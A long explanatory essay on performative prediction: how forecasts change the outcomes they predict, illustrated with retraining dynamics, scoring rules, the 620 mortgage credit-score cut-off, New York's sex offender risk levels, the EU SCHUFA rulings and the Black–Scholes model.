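Hardt shows that if only the ranking matters, the lender can instead rescale the model to a fixed size after each round. This works for positive feedback of any strength, but it can be slow. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on the quality of the item. The method then guarantees only that a measure of the model's distance from the stable signal shrinks by 10% a round, so cutting it to a tenth could take 22 rounds. That might be three weeks for a video platform that retrains every day, but more than two decades for a lender that waits a year for its outcomes.

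### Measuring the feedback

Two rounds of retraining are enough to work out β if nothing else changes. Subtracting one update from the next gives

f_{t+2} − f_{t+1} = [β/(1 + δ)] (f_{t+1} − f_t).

In the table above, where there is no penalty, Ana's forecast falls by 1 day in the first round and by 0.8 in the second, while Ben's rises by 8 days and then by 6.4. For both, the second change is 0.8 times the first, and this ratio is β. The lender can then recover the stable part without waiting for the forecasts to settle, by subtracting β times the first model's forecast from the second model's forecast. This gives 29 − 0.8 × 30 = 5 days for Ana and 18 − 0.8 × 10 = 10 days for Ben.

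This calculation depends heavily on conditions staying the same between rounds. If a recession makes Ana pay two days later in the second round, her forecast becomes 30.2 instead of 28.2, so it falls by 1 day and then rises by 1.2. The lender would calculate that β is −1.2 and conclude that expecting Ana to pay late makes her pay sooner. Hardt notes that the method no longer isolates the feedback when conditions change, unless the lender knows something about how they change.

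The method also stops working once the model is stable, because there are no more changes to compare. Ben's 50 days could be 10 days plus feedback of 0.8 × 50, or 50 days with no feedback at all. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) that data from one model cannot in general distinguish these possibilities if the model always gives the same forecast to people with the same characteristics.

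They also identify situations in which the data can separate them. In one, the forecasts include some random variation, so similar people receive different forecasts. In another, the forecasts come in steps, such as price bands, while the underlying risk changes smoothly. Two borrowers on either side of a step are then nearly alike but pay different rates, like the defendants on either side of Virginia's cut-off. In both cases, the lender must have recorded which forecast each borrower received. Many training sets hold only the borrowers' characteristics and outcomes, which are not enough to estimate the feedback in this way.

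### What the stable-signal result assumes

Hardt's result depends on the assumption that a stable signal exists, and does not show that any particular target has one. The assumption is reasonable for reoffending. In Virginia, among people who did not go to jail or prison, those with high scores reoffended more than those with low scores, which suggests that something other than the sentence contributed to the difference. There may be no such signal for a target that an institution settles simply by acting on the score.

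The simplest version of the result also assumes that feedback is equally strong for everyone. Hardt shows that when it varies, each person's stable forecast is their own stable part divided by (1 − their own β). Suppose Ana has little money to spare, so higher charges affect her more, and her β is 0.9 while Ben's is 0.5. Her stable forecast is 5/0.1 = 50 days and his is 10/0.5 = 20, so the model ranks her as the worse borrower even though, if the forecasts had no effect, she would pay more promptly than he would. A penalty of δ = 1 restores the correct order, with forecasts of about 4.5 days for Ana and 6.7 for Ben, because a heavy penalty makes differences in feedback matter less. But a lender that didn't know how feedback varied would not know how heavy the penalty had to be.

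Finally, every kind of person must stay in the data, although the mix of borrowers can change from round to round without affecting the result. A lender that refuses everyone above a certain risk breaks this condition, as does a police department that never patrols one of its districts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) finds that using only accepted applicants' outcomes can push retraining in the wrong direction and undermine the guarantee that it reaches a stable model. The paper proposes a different training objective that keeps the model within a limited distance of the stable model it would have reached with everyone's outcomes.

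### What rewarding accuracy encourages

In the coin example, a model could lower its error by making the coins easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate this from ordinary learning by splitting performative risk into two parts. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average error of θ on the data that φ produces. A developer can reduce the first term by *learning*, which means fitting present conditions better. The second term is the change in error that comes from changing the conditions, and reducing it is *steering*. Replacing the stable coin model with the optimal one would raise the error on present data from 0.1875 to 0.1944. Using the new model then makes the coins more lopsided, which lowers the error by 0.0111, to 0.1833.

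A lender can end up choosing a model that makes its customers more predictable without intending to. If it tries several models on separate groups of customers and keeps the one with the fewest errors, it will tend to choose a model that has this effect. For example, if people who pay very high rates nearly always default, a model that leads to very high rates may make the fewest errors. Fitting a model to old records doesn't create this tendency, because the new model had no influence on those outcomes.

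People have long used *proper scoring rules* to encourage honest forecasts. These rules give forecasters the highest expected reward for reporting what they really believe. One example is the quadratic rule, which subtracts the squared error from the reward. Proper scoring rules assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the forecast does affect the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is generally not honest, meaning that it doesn't match what the forecaster expects to happen once it is public.

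Their example is a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank, which readers take into account when deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the published chance is p, the actual chance is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual chance of a run equals the forecast. Under the quadratic rule, the expected penalty is 0.09 for 10% and 90%, and 0.24 for 60%. If it publishes a forecast of 100%, the actual chance of a run is 94.6%, but the expected penalty is only 0.054. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore announce that a run was certain.

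Such errors need not be small. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of events with five possible outcomes, where the forecast influenced the outcome in a randomly chosen way. In 948 cases, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. For events with two outcomes, they prove that a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. No proper scoring rule can do this with three or more outcomes. Even with two, the stakes vary so much that a human expert might have to be paid millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a narrower model with two outcomes and finds a simple class of rules that removes the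 incentive to manipulate.

Ordinary retraining avoids the problem in a different way, because each round treats the latest outcomes as fixed and looks for the forecast that fits them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if this process settles on a forecast, that forecast is honest, though it may still be harmful. In the bank example, retraining leads to a forecast of 10% from any starting point below 60%, and to 90% from any starting point above it. Both forecasts are correct once reached, but the bank's chances of survival depend on the forecast the newspaper happened to start with.

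Making a separate forecast for each possible decision doesn't remove the incentive either. Suppose a parole agency can send a man to a supervised hostel, where he has a 40% chance of reoffending, or back to prison, after which the chance is 80%. The agency always picks the option with the lower forecast. An honest forecaster reports 40% and 80%, the man goes to the hostel, and the expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A forecaster who instead reports 85% for the hostel and 80% for prison gets the man sent back to prison, where the expected error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Because the man doesn't go to the hostel, nobody tests the false figure for it.

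Boeken and colleagues prove that conventional scoring rules fail in this way in general, and offer two remedies. The first ties part of the forecaster's reward to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, so that sending the man to prison would reduce the forecaster's reward. The second scores only the gap between the forecast and the actual probability, leaving out the unpredictability of the outcome. In the bank example, a forecast of 100% would then score worse than any of the three honest forecasts, which have no gap. The gap is harder to measure than an ordinary error because the actual probability can't be determined from a single outcome.

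### How much power a forecaster has

How much anyone can gain by steering depends on how much influence they have. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure this by asking how far a firm could change people's data by changing its model. If z(u) is person u's present data and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm used model f, then the firm's *performative power* is

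P = the largest value, over every model f the firm could use, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

Measuring the effect of any single change of model gives a lower limit on this power. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model fitted to existing data has a performative risk at most 4KP above that of the best possible model, where K is again the rate at which the error can change with the data. A firm with little power therefore has little to gain from steering instead of learning.

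This power is weaker when people have alternatives. In the earlier game with a cut-off score, a loan was worth $500 to each applicant and a point cost $10, so applicants would pay for up to 50 points. If another lender offers them an unconditional loan worth $400 to them, only $100 depends on the first lender's decision, and they will pay for at most 10 points. In a simple model with two lenders whose loans are perfect substitutes, Hardt and colleagues find that each lender's power falls to zero once neither can gain by changing its rule, at least among rules that don't lose money. Real loans are rarely such close substitutes. Defendants have even less choice, because they can't take their case to a court with a more lenient risk assessment tool.

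Hardt and colleagues also show that competition links the two kinds of model in Perdomo and colleagues' framework. As the number of firms sharing the same influence grows, the market approaches a performatively stable model, whereas a monopolist would choose the performatively optimal one. Applied to the coin example, if C lenders share the influence equally and each minimises its own error, they settle at

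θ = μ/[1 − ε(1 + 1/C)].

This gives 0.333 for one lender, 0.286 for two and 0.256 for ten, and approaches 0.25 as more lenders enter. The figure would return to 0.333 if the ten lenders colluded, or if they all bought their scores from one company that chose its model to minimise error.

Competition removes lenders' incentive to exaggerate, but their forecasts still affect outcomes. When there are very many lenders, they forecast that 75% of borrowers with X = +1 will miss a payment, and 75% do. The rate would have been 70% without the forecasts, but no lender is large enough to lower it by changing its own model.

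## When the score becomes the definition

In the retraining examples, the outcome remained separate from the forecast. Ben paid late partly because of his score, but anyone could check whether he was late by counting the days. An institution can also write the score into its rules, so that the score itself gives a person the status. A lender that examines applicants with credit scores below 620 more closely is using the score as evidence about repayment. If the lender makes everyone below 620 ineligible for a loan, the score is part of what "eligible" means.

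One way to tell whether a score is evidence of a status or confers it is to ask whether the institution would ever say that a correctly calculated score was wrong about someone. Correcting the inputs doesn't count, because every lender will agree that Ruth's score should change if a credit bureau puts a stranger's unpaid bill on her file. The test applies when her file is accurate and the bureau has correctly calculated her score as 600. If the lender can still find that she is a good risk and lend to her, the score is evidence. Otherwise it confers the status, and Ruth is in the position of a player in Hart's game of scorer's discretion, except that a formula has replaced the scorer. The institution's practice matters more than its written policy, which may allow exceptions that nobody ever makes.

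### How 620 became a minimum

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, so their rules shape who can get a mortgage. In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman quote a 1995 letter from Freddie Mac to lenders about FICO scores, the credit scores designed by Fair Isaac. For scores above 660, lenders needed to do only a basic review of the applicant's credit history. The review had to be comprehensive for scores between 620 and 660, and "particularly detailed" for scores below 620. Freddie Mac considered a score below 620 a strong sign that the applicant would not repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances. Fannie Mae adopted similar tiers and told lenders in 1997 that it set no minimum score.

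At this stage, a low score was a reason to check whether it was right. Both companies built the tiers into software that lenders used to assess applications. The software could recommend approving a loan or referring it to a human underwriter, but not rejecting it. The underwriter might ask about savings, irregular income or a recent job loss, and could still approve the loan.

It may seem odd to treat 619 and 620 so differently when the risk is almost the same. Bubb and Kaufman explain it with a simple model. An investigation has a fixed cost, so a lender either does one or doesn't. If c is that cost as a share of the loan, and s is the chance that it exposes a future defaulter, the lender should investigate when

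chance of default > c/s.

For example, if a lender loses all of a $100,000 loan when a borrower defaults, and a $1,500 investigation catches half of future defaulters, the cut-off for investigating is 0.015/0.5, or 3%. Among 1,000 applicants just on the risky side of it, about 30 would default without an investigation. The investigation screens out 15 of them, leaving 15 defaults in 985 loans, or 1.5%. Among 1,000 applicants just on the safe side, who aren't investigated, about 30 default, or 3%, which is twice the rate among the applicants with slightly worse scores.

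Bubb and Kaufman studied mortgages from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. They found that the share at least 61 days late within three years jumped by 3.3 percentage points, from 23.2%, at a credit score of 620. The cut-off also affected loans too large for the two companies to buy, with 1,530 going to people who scored 619 and 3,238 to people who scored 620.

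*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) had found a similar pattern in subprime loans with little documentation of income, but explained it differently. They argued that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with scores above 620, so lenders had less reason to check borrowers whose loans they would soon sell. Bubb and Kaufman replied that in their main sample the share of loans sold did not rise at 620. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) used data that included loans banks had kept, and maintained that both the chance of selling a subprime loan and the time it took to sell affected screening. Bubb and Kaufman have good evidence of where the cut-off came from, because the letters gave lenders instructions on screening, but investors' preferences could still have strengthened it. Under either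 explanation, an analyst who compared defaults at 619 and 620 would learn more about how lenders screened than about the borrowers.

The cut-offs also changed the industry's vocabulary. Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, describes the earlier system, in which lenders used thick rulebooks to grade loans from A to D, and one lender's A- could look like another's B. Freddie Mac intended a score of 660 as a soft minimum, but it soon became the benchmark for a "prime" loan. A report to a US Senate committee treated the FICO score as equivalent to creditworthiness. Poon objects that people had thought of creditworthiness as a personal quality close to character, whereas the score ranks a borrower against others and changes with recent behaviour. In 1998 about 30% of non-prime mortgages had a credit score in their data file, and by 2003 nearly all did. Lenders could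 then decide whether a borrower was subprime without asking how likely she was to repay.

The hard minimum came later, in December 2009, when Fannie Mae raised its minimum score from 580 to 620. A spokesperson told HousingWire that recent loans to people below 620 had become seriously delinquent about nine times as often as others. That is strong evidence about the group, but Fannie Mae's software applied the rule to every member of it, ruling out an applicant with a score of 619 however good the rest of her file was. Fannie Mae still allowed exceptions for some loans that underwriters reviewed by hand.

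The rule also limited the evidence available for evaluating it. Fannie Mae later considered judging couples by their average score instead of the lower of the two. With a minimum of 620, a couple with scores of 600 and 680 would fail on the lower score but pass on the average, 640. Fannie Mae's *Another Step to Unlock Homeownership for Underserved Borrowers* reports that the average better predicted how a loan would perform. The company tested this on loans it had bought between 2000 and 2010 because the 620 minimum did not exist before December 2009. Under the minimum, it had bought few loans made to couples who would pass only on the average.

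### After the minimum

From 16 November 2025, Fannie Mae replaced the minimum credit score of 620 for new applications to its software with a "minimum credit risk standard" based on the software's own assessment, according to its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025). National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025) notes that Freddie Mac had already made a similar change. The new standard considers more of the applicant's circumstances, but it is still a cut-off. Applicants could look up their credit score and see that they were a point short, but they have no comparable way to look up the software's assessment. Individual lenders can also keep the 620 minimum, as Pennymac has done for one type of refinancing.

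Borrowers also no longer have a single score to compare with a cutoff. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Its *Credit Scores* (2026) explains that since 9 September 2026, lenders selling loans to the two companies have been able to choose between the older FICO model and a competitor, VantageScore 4.0, for each loan. FHFA has also approved a newer model, FICO 10T, but lenders cannot yet use it for these sales. HUD has announced that the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will permit both VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T.

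If a woman scores 612 on one model and 634 on another, whether she meets a minimum of 620 depends on which model is used. FHFA prefers the newer models because they predict default better and can take rent payments into account, so the choice of model seems less arbitrary than the choice between a 90-day and a 180-day definition of default. The two companies have published scores from both newer models for loans going back to 2013. Outsiders can compare these scores with what borrowers did, but the comparison makes sense only if the scores are evidence of something other than themselves.

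Falling below a lender's minimum credit score can also affect repayment. *The Effects of Mortgage Credit Availability* (Laufer and Paciorek, 2022) used changes in lenders' minimum scores to measure what happens to people who fall below them. Their borrowing dropped sharply for up to two years and did not recover within four. Access to new mortgage credit made people less likely to fall behind on their other debts, so a minimum score may worsen the payment records of some of the people it excludes.

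### Black–Scholes and the kinds of performativity

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie worked out a vocabulary for such effects in a study of financial markets, *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). Its main case is the Black–Scholes model of option prices. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, K, on a fixed date. If S is the share's price today, T is the time left and r is the interest rate, the model gives the option's price as

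C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T]/(σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

N(d) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below d, and σ is the share's volatility, or how much its price tends to vary. Traders can look up everything except σ, but they can work backwards from an option's market price to the σ that would produce it, its *implied volatility*. A share has only one volatility in the model, so options on it with different fixed prices should all imply the same σ.

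When an organised options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices often differed substantially from the model's. Traders began to carry printed sheets of model prices, which Fischer Black, one of the model's inventors, sold by subscription. They bought options priced below the sheet values and sold those priced above them, which pushed prices towards the model's. By 1986 the implied volatilities of options on the main share index were nearly equal.

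MacKenzie distinguishes four things that can happen when people use a model. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) applies the first three to machine learning and holds that models in use show at least the second. The table adds possible counterparts in credit.

| Kind of performativity | What happens | In options | In credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | People use the model | Traders consult the price sheets | Lenders put scores in loan files |
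| Effective | Its use changes what happens | Traders buy and sell different options | People below a minimum borrow less |
| Barnesian | What happens becomes more like the model | Prices move towards the formula | High interest rates push "bad risks" into default |
| Counterperformative | What happens becomes less like the model | Selling based on the model makes prices jump | Lenders rely on the score and stop checking what it leaves out |

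MacKenzie named the third kind after Barry Barnes, whose account of self-referring beliefs inspired it. This kind is hard to prove. Prices might have approached the formula because it was right and traders gradually learned this. Trading also became cheaper in those years, which made the model's assumption of costless trading more realistic. But the poor early fit counts against the idea that the model merely described how the market already worked.

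The model fit option prices well until the crash of 19 October 1987, when futures on the S&P 500 share index fell 29% in a day. Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein later calculated that, on the model's assumptions, the chance of such a fall was about 1 in 10^160. Traders have since charged more for options that protect against a large drop. For example, with a share price of $100 and an interest rate of zero, the model's price for a three-month option to sell at $80 is 4 cents if volatility is 20% and 40 cents if it is 30%. If traders charge 40 cents for that option but price options near $100 as though volatility were 20%, no single volatility fits both prices.

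Use of the theory may have contributed to the crash. Many funds had bought "portfolio insurance", which applied option theory to limit their losses by selling index futures as prices fell. If enough funds do this at once, their selling makes prices fall further and in jumps, but the model assumes prices move smoothly. MacKenzie suggests this was counterperformativity, but how much of the crash it explains is disputed.

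Credit scoring may have failed in a similar way. Rajan, Seru and Vig, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, they relied more on information that fits in a file, such as the credit score, to set interest rates. A default model fitted to the earlier years then predicted too few defaults, especially for borrowers with low scores or little documentation. Once lenders had stopped asking the questions that used to screen out the riskiest borrowers with a score of 640, that score was weaker evidence that a borrower would repay. This is only partly a case of counterperformativity, since lenders could have stopped asking because they wanted to sell the loans, not just because they trusted the score.

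Under Barnesian performativity, unlike under a definition, the world can stop matching the model. Option prices could move away from the formula in 1987 because buyers and sellers were still setting them. If the exchange had defined an option's price as whatever the formula gave, no crash could have shown a mismatch. The trouble would have appeared elsewhere, perhaps as a shortage of sellers at the official price. Likewise, no repayment record could have shown that an applicant with a score of 619 was eligible under a 620 minimum, though repayment records could have shown that the minimum was a bad one.

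### New York's three levels

New York's Sex Offender Registration Act sorts people convicted of sex offences into three levels by their risk of a repeat offence. Level 1 means the risk is low, Level 2 means it is moderate, and Level 3 means it is high and the person is a threat to public safety. To recommend a level, the state's Board of Examiners of Sex Offenders adds up points for 15 factors, including the victim's age, the offender's record and his conduct in custody. Its guidelines turn the total into a presumptive level.

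| Points | Presumptive level | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0–70 | 1 | Usually 20 years on the register; no entry on the public website |
| 75–105 | 2 | Lifetime registration, with a right to seek release from it after 30 years; entry on the public website |
| 110–300 | 3 | Lifetime registration; entry on the public website; address check in person every 90 days |

Frank, an invented defendant, has 75 points for the offence itself, 10 because he was 20 or younger at his first sexual offence, and 15 for a history of drug abuse. His total of 100 puts him in Level 2. The Board then adds 10 points because he denies responsibility, which brings him to 110 and puts him in Level 3. Some facts lead to a presumptive Level 3 whatever the total, such as an earlier felony conviction for a sex crime or a recent threat to commit another sexual or violent crime.

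A court makes the final decision after a hearing, where Frank can challenge his classification. He can argue that the points are wrong, for instance because he has accepted responsibility. Prosecutors must prove the facts behind the points by clear and convincing evidence. He can also accept that 110 is the correct total but argue that it overstates how dangerous he is, perhaps because a stroke has left him unable to move without help.

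For the second argument, the guidelines let the court depart from the presumptive level if an aggravating or mitigating factor is "of a kind, or to a degree" that they don't adequately take into account. Under *People v. Gillotti* (2014), a decision of New York's highest court, the judge first decides whether the alleged factor is of that kind or degree, then whether the party relying on it has proved it, and finally whether a departure is needed to avoid overstating or understating the person's dangerousness and risk of reoffending. A defendant who wants a lower level has to show only that the factor more likely than not exists, while prosecutors who want a higher one need clear and convincing evidence.

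New York's points are evidence by the test of whether officials can say that a score is wrong about someone, because the statute gives judges something to compare the points with. But the comparison is limited. Frank could not succeed just by arguing that 10 points for denial is too many, since the guidelines already take denial into account. Under the guidelines, courts should also expect departures to be the exception. Experts chose the factors and weights using published research, so a total of 110 doesn't correspond to any measured chance of reoffending. Reoffending rates alone could not show that the bands are in the wrong place, because the guidelines count the harm of a possible new offence as well as its likelihood.

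Once the court has decided, Frank has the duties of a Level 3 offender even if he is harmless. He can ask the court once a year to change his level, so he can still dispute whether it matches his risk. The federal registration law of 2006 assigns people to tiers mainly by the offence on their record, not by their risk, so someone correctly placed in the highest tier may pose little risk.

### The SCHUFA ruling

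American lenders and New York courts apply written cut-offs. A score can have the same effect without a written rule if everyone who receives it acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a case in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a German applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method, but said that the details were a trade secret and that the lender had made the decision.

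Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court held that calculating a score is such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse loans to consumers with poor scores in almost all cases.

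The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender how the score was produced, and the lender generally wouldn't know. The agency would know, but could say that it hadn't made a decision. Under the ruling, an agency whose score lenders rely on in this way may produce it only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. When the exception is consent or the needs of a contract, the person must at least have the right to have a human intervene, to put their case and to contest the decision.

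The legal character of a score therefore depends on how lenders use it. The same 20% risk estimate counts as part of an automated decision if banks nearly always follow it, but only as information if they weigh it against many other factors. The agency may not know how much weight each lender gives its scores, so it may not know how the law treats them. The ruling also does not specify how often a lender must depart from a score to no longer be drawing strongly on it.

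A right to contest a score is of little use to someone who can't find out how it was produced. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had actually been used. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

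Neither ruling determines whether a score is correct. OQ could use these rights to discover, for example, that SCHUFA had penalised a recent change of address, and to argue that the move had nothing to do with repayment. A person reviewing the case could agree only if the lender was still trying to judge whether OQ would repay. If the lender's policy was to accept scores above a certain number, the reviewer could only check the score.

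### What a fixed rule gains and loses

Discretion has its own problems. Poon reports that before lenders adopted scores, mortgage brokers who earned commission would "cleanse" applicants' credit reports by hand to get loans through. A published minimum is harder to manipulate, and an applicant who falls below it can check the figure, see how far short she is and see whether others with the same score got the same answer. Outsiders can also study it more easily, as they can with Virginia's cut-off for sentencing.

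People may forget what the rule was for. Eaglin argues in *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* that this has happened in American sentencing, where "danger" and "risk" used to mean different things and now mean the same. If "dangerous" means "high-scoring", a lawyer no longer has a word to distinguish a client who is likely to miss parole meetings from one who is likely to hurt someone. Eaglin's argument is historical, and it is hard to show that the scoring tools caused the change in language.

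Collins (2018) adds in *Punishing Risk* that developers built many of these tools to help prison and probation staff decide how to supervise and treat people after sentencing. The developers of one widely used tool state that it should not help determine the just penalty. Courts use such tools at sentencing anyway, which Collins compares to prescribing a drug for an unapproved condition. A score that correctly identifies someone as needing drug treatment can then become a reason to imprison them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to prevent this with the limits it set in *State v. Loomis*.

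De Unánue and Sobrino would judge a model by whether using it has the effects the institution wants, compared with what the institution did before. This test works even for a score that confers a status, because one can still check whether a 620 minimum reduced losses or Level 3 registration prevented crimes. But the test evaluates the rule as a whole, and a rule can improve on the old practice and still be wrong about Ruth.

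How well an appeal protects her depends on what it can consider. If it covers only the inputs, it will remove a stranger's debt from her file, but she can't challenge the formula. If she can also argue that the score is correctly calculated but she is still a good risk, the lender has to judge her creditworthiness separately from the score. Appeals of this kind also produce evidence about the formula. Suppose underwriters approve 60 applicants whose scores imply a 15% risk of default, because a single medical bill lowered each score. If only 2 of them default, instead of the expected 9, the lender has good grounds for changing how the score treats medical bills.

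Overrides can also bring back the faults that the rule was meant to remove. An underwriter may make exceptions for friends, or for applicants who remind him of himself, and he may avoid some defaults through careful selection that his written reasons don't mention. Requiring reasons at least lets a second person check whether applicants with the same medical bill were treated the same. New York's departure procedure has this advantage over the Virginia judges' leniency with young defendants whatever the score, because a New York judge has to name the factor, find that the evidence supports it and defend the decision on appeal.

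## What accuracy shows, and which tests would show more

Morgenstern worried that publishing a forecast would make it wrong. The opposite problem is at least as serious. Forecasters can nearly always find forecasts that match what happens, even when those forecasts contain no information about the people they describe. A lender or court that wants to know what its model is right about therefore needs evidence besides accuracy.

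### Why a correct forecast can exist

In 1954, Simon proved that a published election forecast can be correct even if it changes how people vote. Suppose voters like to help an underdog, so a candidate's share of the vote is 66% minus one-fifth of the share a newspaper forecasts for her. If the newspaper forecasts 60%, she gets 54%, and if it forecasts 50%, she gets 56%. Publishing either forecast makes it wrong, as Morgenstern feared, but a forecast of 55% comes true.

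A graph shows why such a forecast exists. The horizontal axis is the published forecast and the vertical axis is the outcome that follows, both from 0% to 100%. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of actual outcomes starts on or above the diagonal, because the outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0%. It ends on or below the diagonal, because the outcome can't be higher than a forecast of 100%. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

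In symbols, if g(p) is the outcome that follows a forecast of p, then g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 1, so a continuous g has at least one point where

g(p) = p.

Mathematicians call this a fixed point. The 1954 proofs by Simon and by Grunberg and Modigliani assume that outcomes change without jumps as the prediction changes, and they do not show how to find a fixed point.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes both limits. The chance of an event often jumps as the forecast changes, because schools, courts and lenders often act when a score crosses a threshold. In Perdomo's example, the chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster can toss a coin each time to choose between announcing 50% and 50.1%. The event happens 51% of the time after the first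 announcement and 49.1% after the second, so the average outcome and the average forecast are both 50.05%.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently by learning from outcomes, however the outcomes respond to the forecasts. The forecasts can match outcomes within many groups of people, whereas the 1954 theorems covered only the overall average. One method uses the past errors for people with characteristics similar to each new person's. If low forecasts for them were too low and high forecasts too high, it picks the value in between at which those errors balance. The finished forecaster then handles each case with a rule chosen at random from those it used while learning. Halving the remaining error takes four times as many cases. The proof assumes that forecasts affect only outcomes, so it does not cover applicants who change their credit files to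 suit the model.

Such a guarantee can mean little, as in the case of the college that helps every student with a forecast dropout risk of at least 50%. Students there drop out unless they get help. A forecaster could randomly give half of them a risk of 49.9% and the other half 50%. The first half would all drop out and the second half would all stay. About 50% would drop out overall, so the forecasts would look calibrated to anyone who treated the two figures as the same, even though the random split alone determined who dropped out.

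### Accurate forecasts of nothing

In Perdomo's example, the calibrated forecasts are all close to 50%, and their average squared error is about 0.25. A forecaster who always announced 0%, or always 100%, would have an error of only 0.01, even though each forecast would be one percentage point away from the true probability. The calibrated forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest error of any forecast available. Perdomo also proves that forecasts calibrated in this way are performatively stable when developers measure squared error, so retraining would not correct them.

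The problem is clearest in the limiting case where the chance of the outcome always equals the forecast, so the curve of outcomes on the graph lies exactly along the diagonal. For example, a parole board might take a model's forecast p of the probability that it will refuse a prisoner, then use a random number to refuse him with that probability. The average squared error is then p(1 − p).

| Forecast for every prisoner | Share the board refuses | Average squared error |
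|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Every row is perfectly calibrated. A developer who chose the model with the lowest error would get one that forecast 0% or 100% for each prisoner, but the error wouldn't help the developer decide which prisoners should get 0% and which should get 100%. One model might give 0% to Daniel and 100% to Frank, and another the reverse, and whichever model the board used would be right about both men.

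This is an example of a target with no stable signal. In Hardt's formula for the average outcome, αf* + βh, the limiting case has α = 0 and β = 1, so the outcome depends entirely on the model. Retraining any model gives back the same model, so every model is stable. If the feedback were slightly weaker, retraining would expose the problem. With α = 0 and β = 0.8, and forecasts measured as deviations from 50%, a first forecast of 90% would become 82%, then 75.6%, and eventually 50% for everyone.

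Few real outcomes are determined entirely by the score that predicts them. Credit refusals come closest, when lenders simply follow the score. Default and reoffending depend partly on how institutions act on the score and partly on stable differences between people. A calibration table can look the same whatever the balance between the two. Researchers would have to vary how institutions use the score to find out how much of the outcome exists without it.

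### Hiding the score at random

The most direct test is to calculate a score for everyone and show it to the decision-maker in only some cases, chosen at random. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment, which Imai and colleagues studied in Dane County, Wisconsin. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges saw a defendant's Public Safety Assessment, a score that predicts missed court dates and new crimes before trial, only in randomly chosen cases. The researchers then followed defendants for two years.

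Seeing the score made almost no difference to judges' decisions overall, though it made them more lenient towards women. Defendants' later behaviour showed few notable differences. The score therefore probably didn't produce much of its own accuracy by influencing these judges. The result could be different in a court where judges follow the score closely.

Suppose police rearrest 40% of defendants with a forecast of 40% when the judge sees the score, but only 34% when the judge doesn't. The forecast is calibrated in ordinary use, but showing the judge the score accounts for 6 of the 40 percentage points. If the rate is 40% in both groups, showing the score isn't what makes the forecast accurate. That result would rule out only the effect of the score itself, because judges who can't see it still detain people, and their decisions may change how those people behave.

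Such experiments need many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 34% and 40%, researchers would need about 1,000 defendants with that forecast in each group. If the true difference were 3 points, they would need about 4,100. A judge who sees the score in some cases may also think differently about the others, which would make the groups too similar. Or the judge may pay unusual attention to a score that appears only half the time. In an earlier trial, caseworkers who helped people find jobs largely ignored a tool's recommendations, so the trial provided little evidence about whether following them would have worked.

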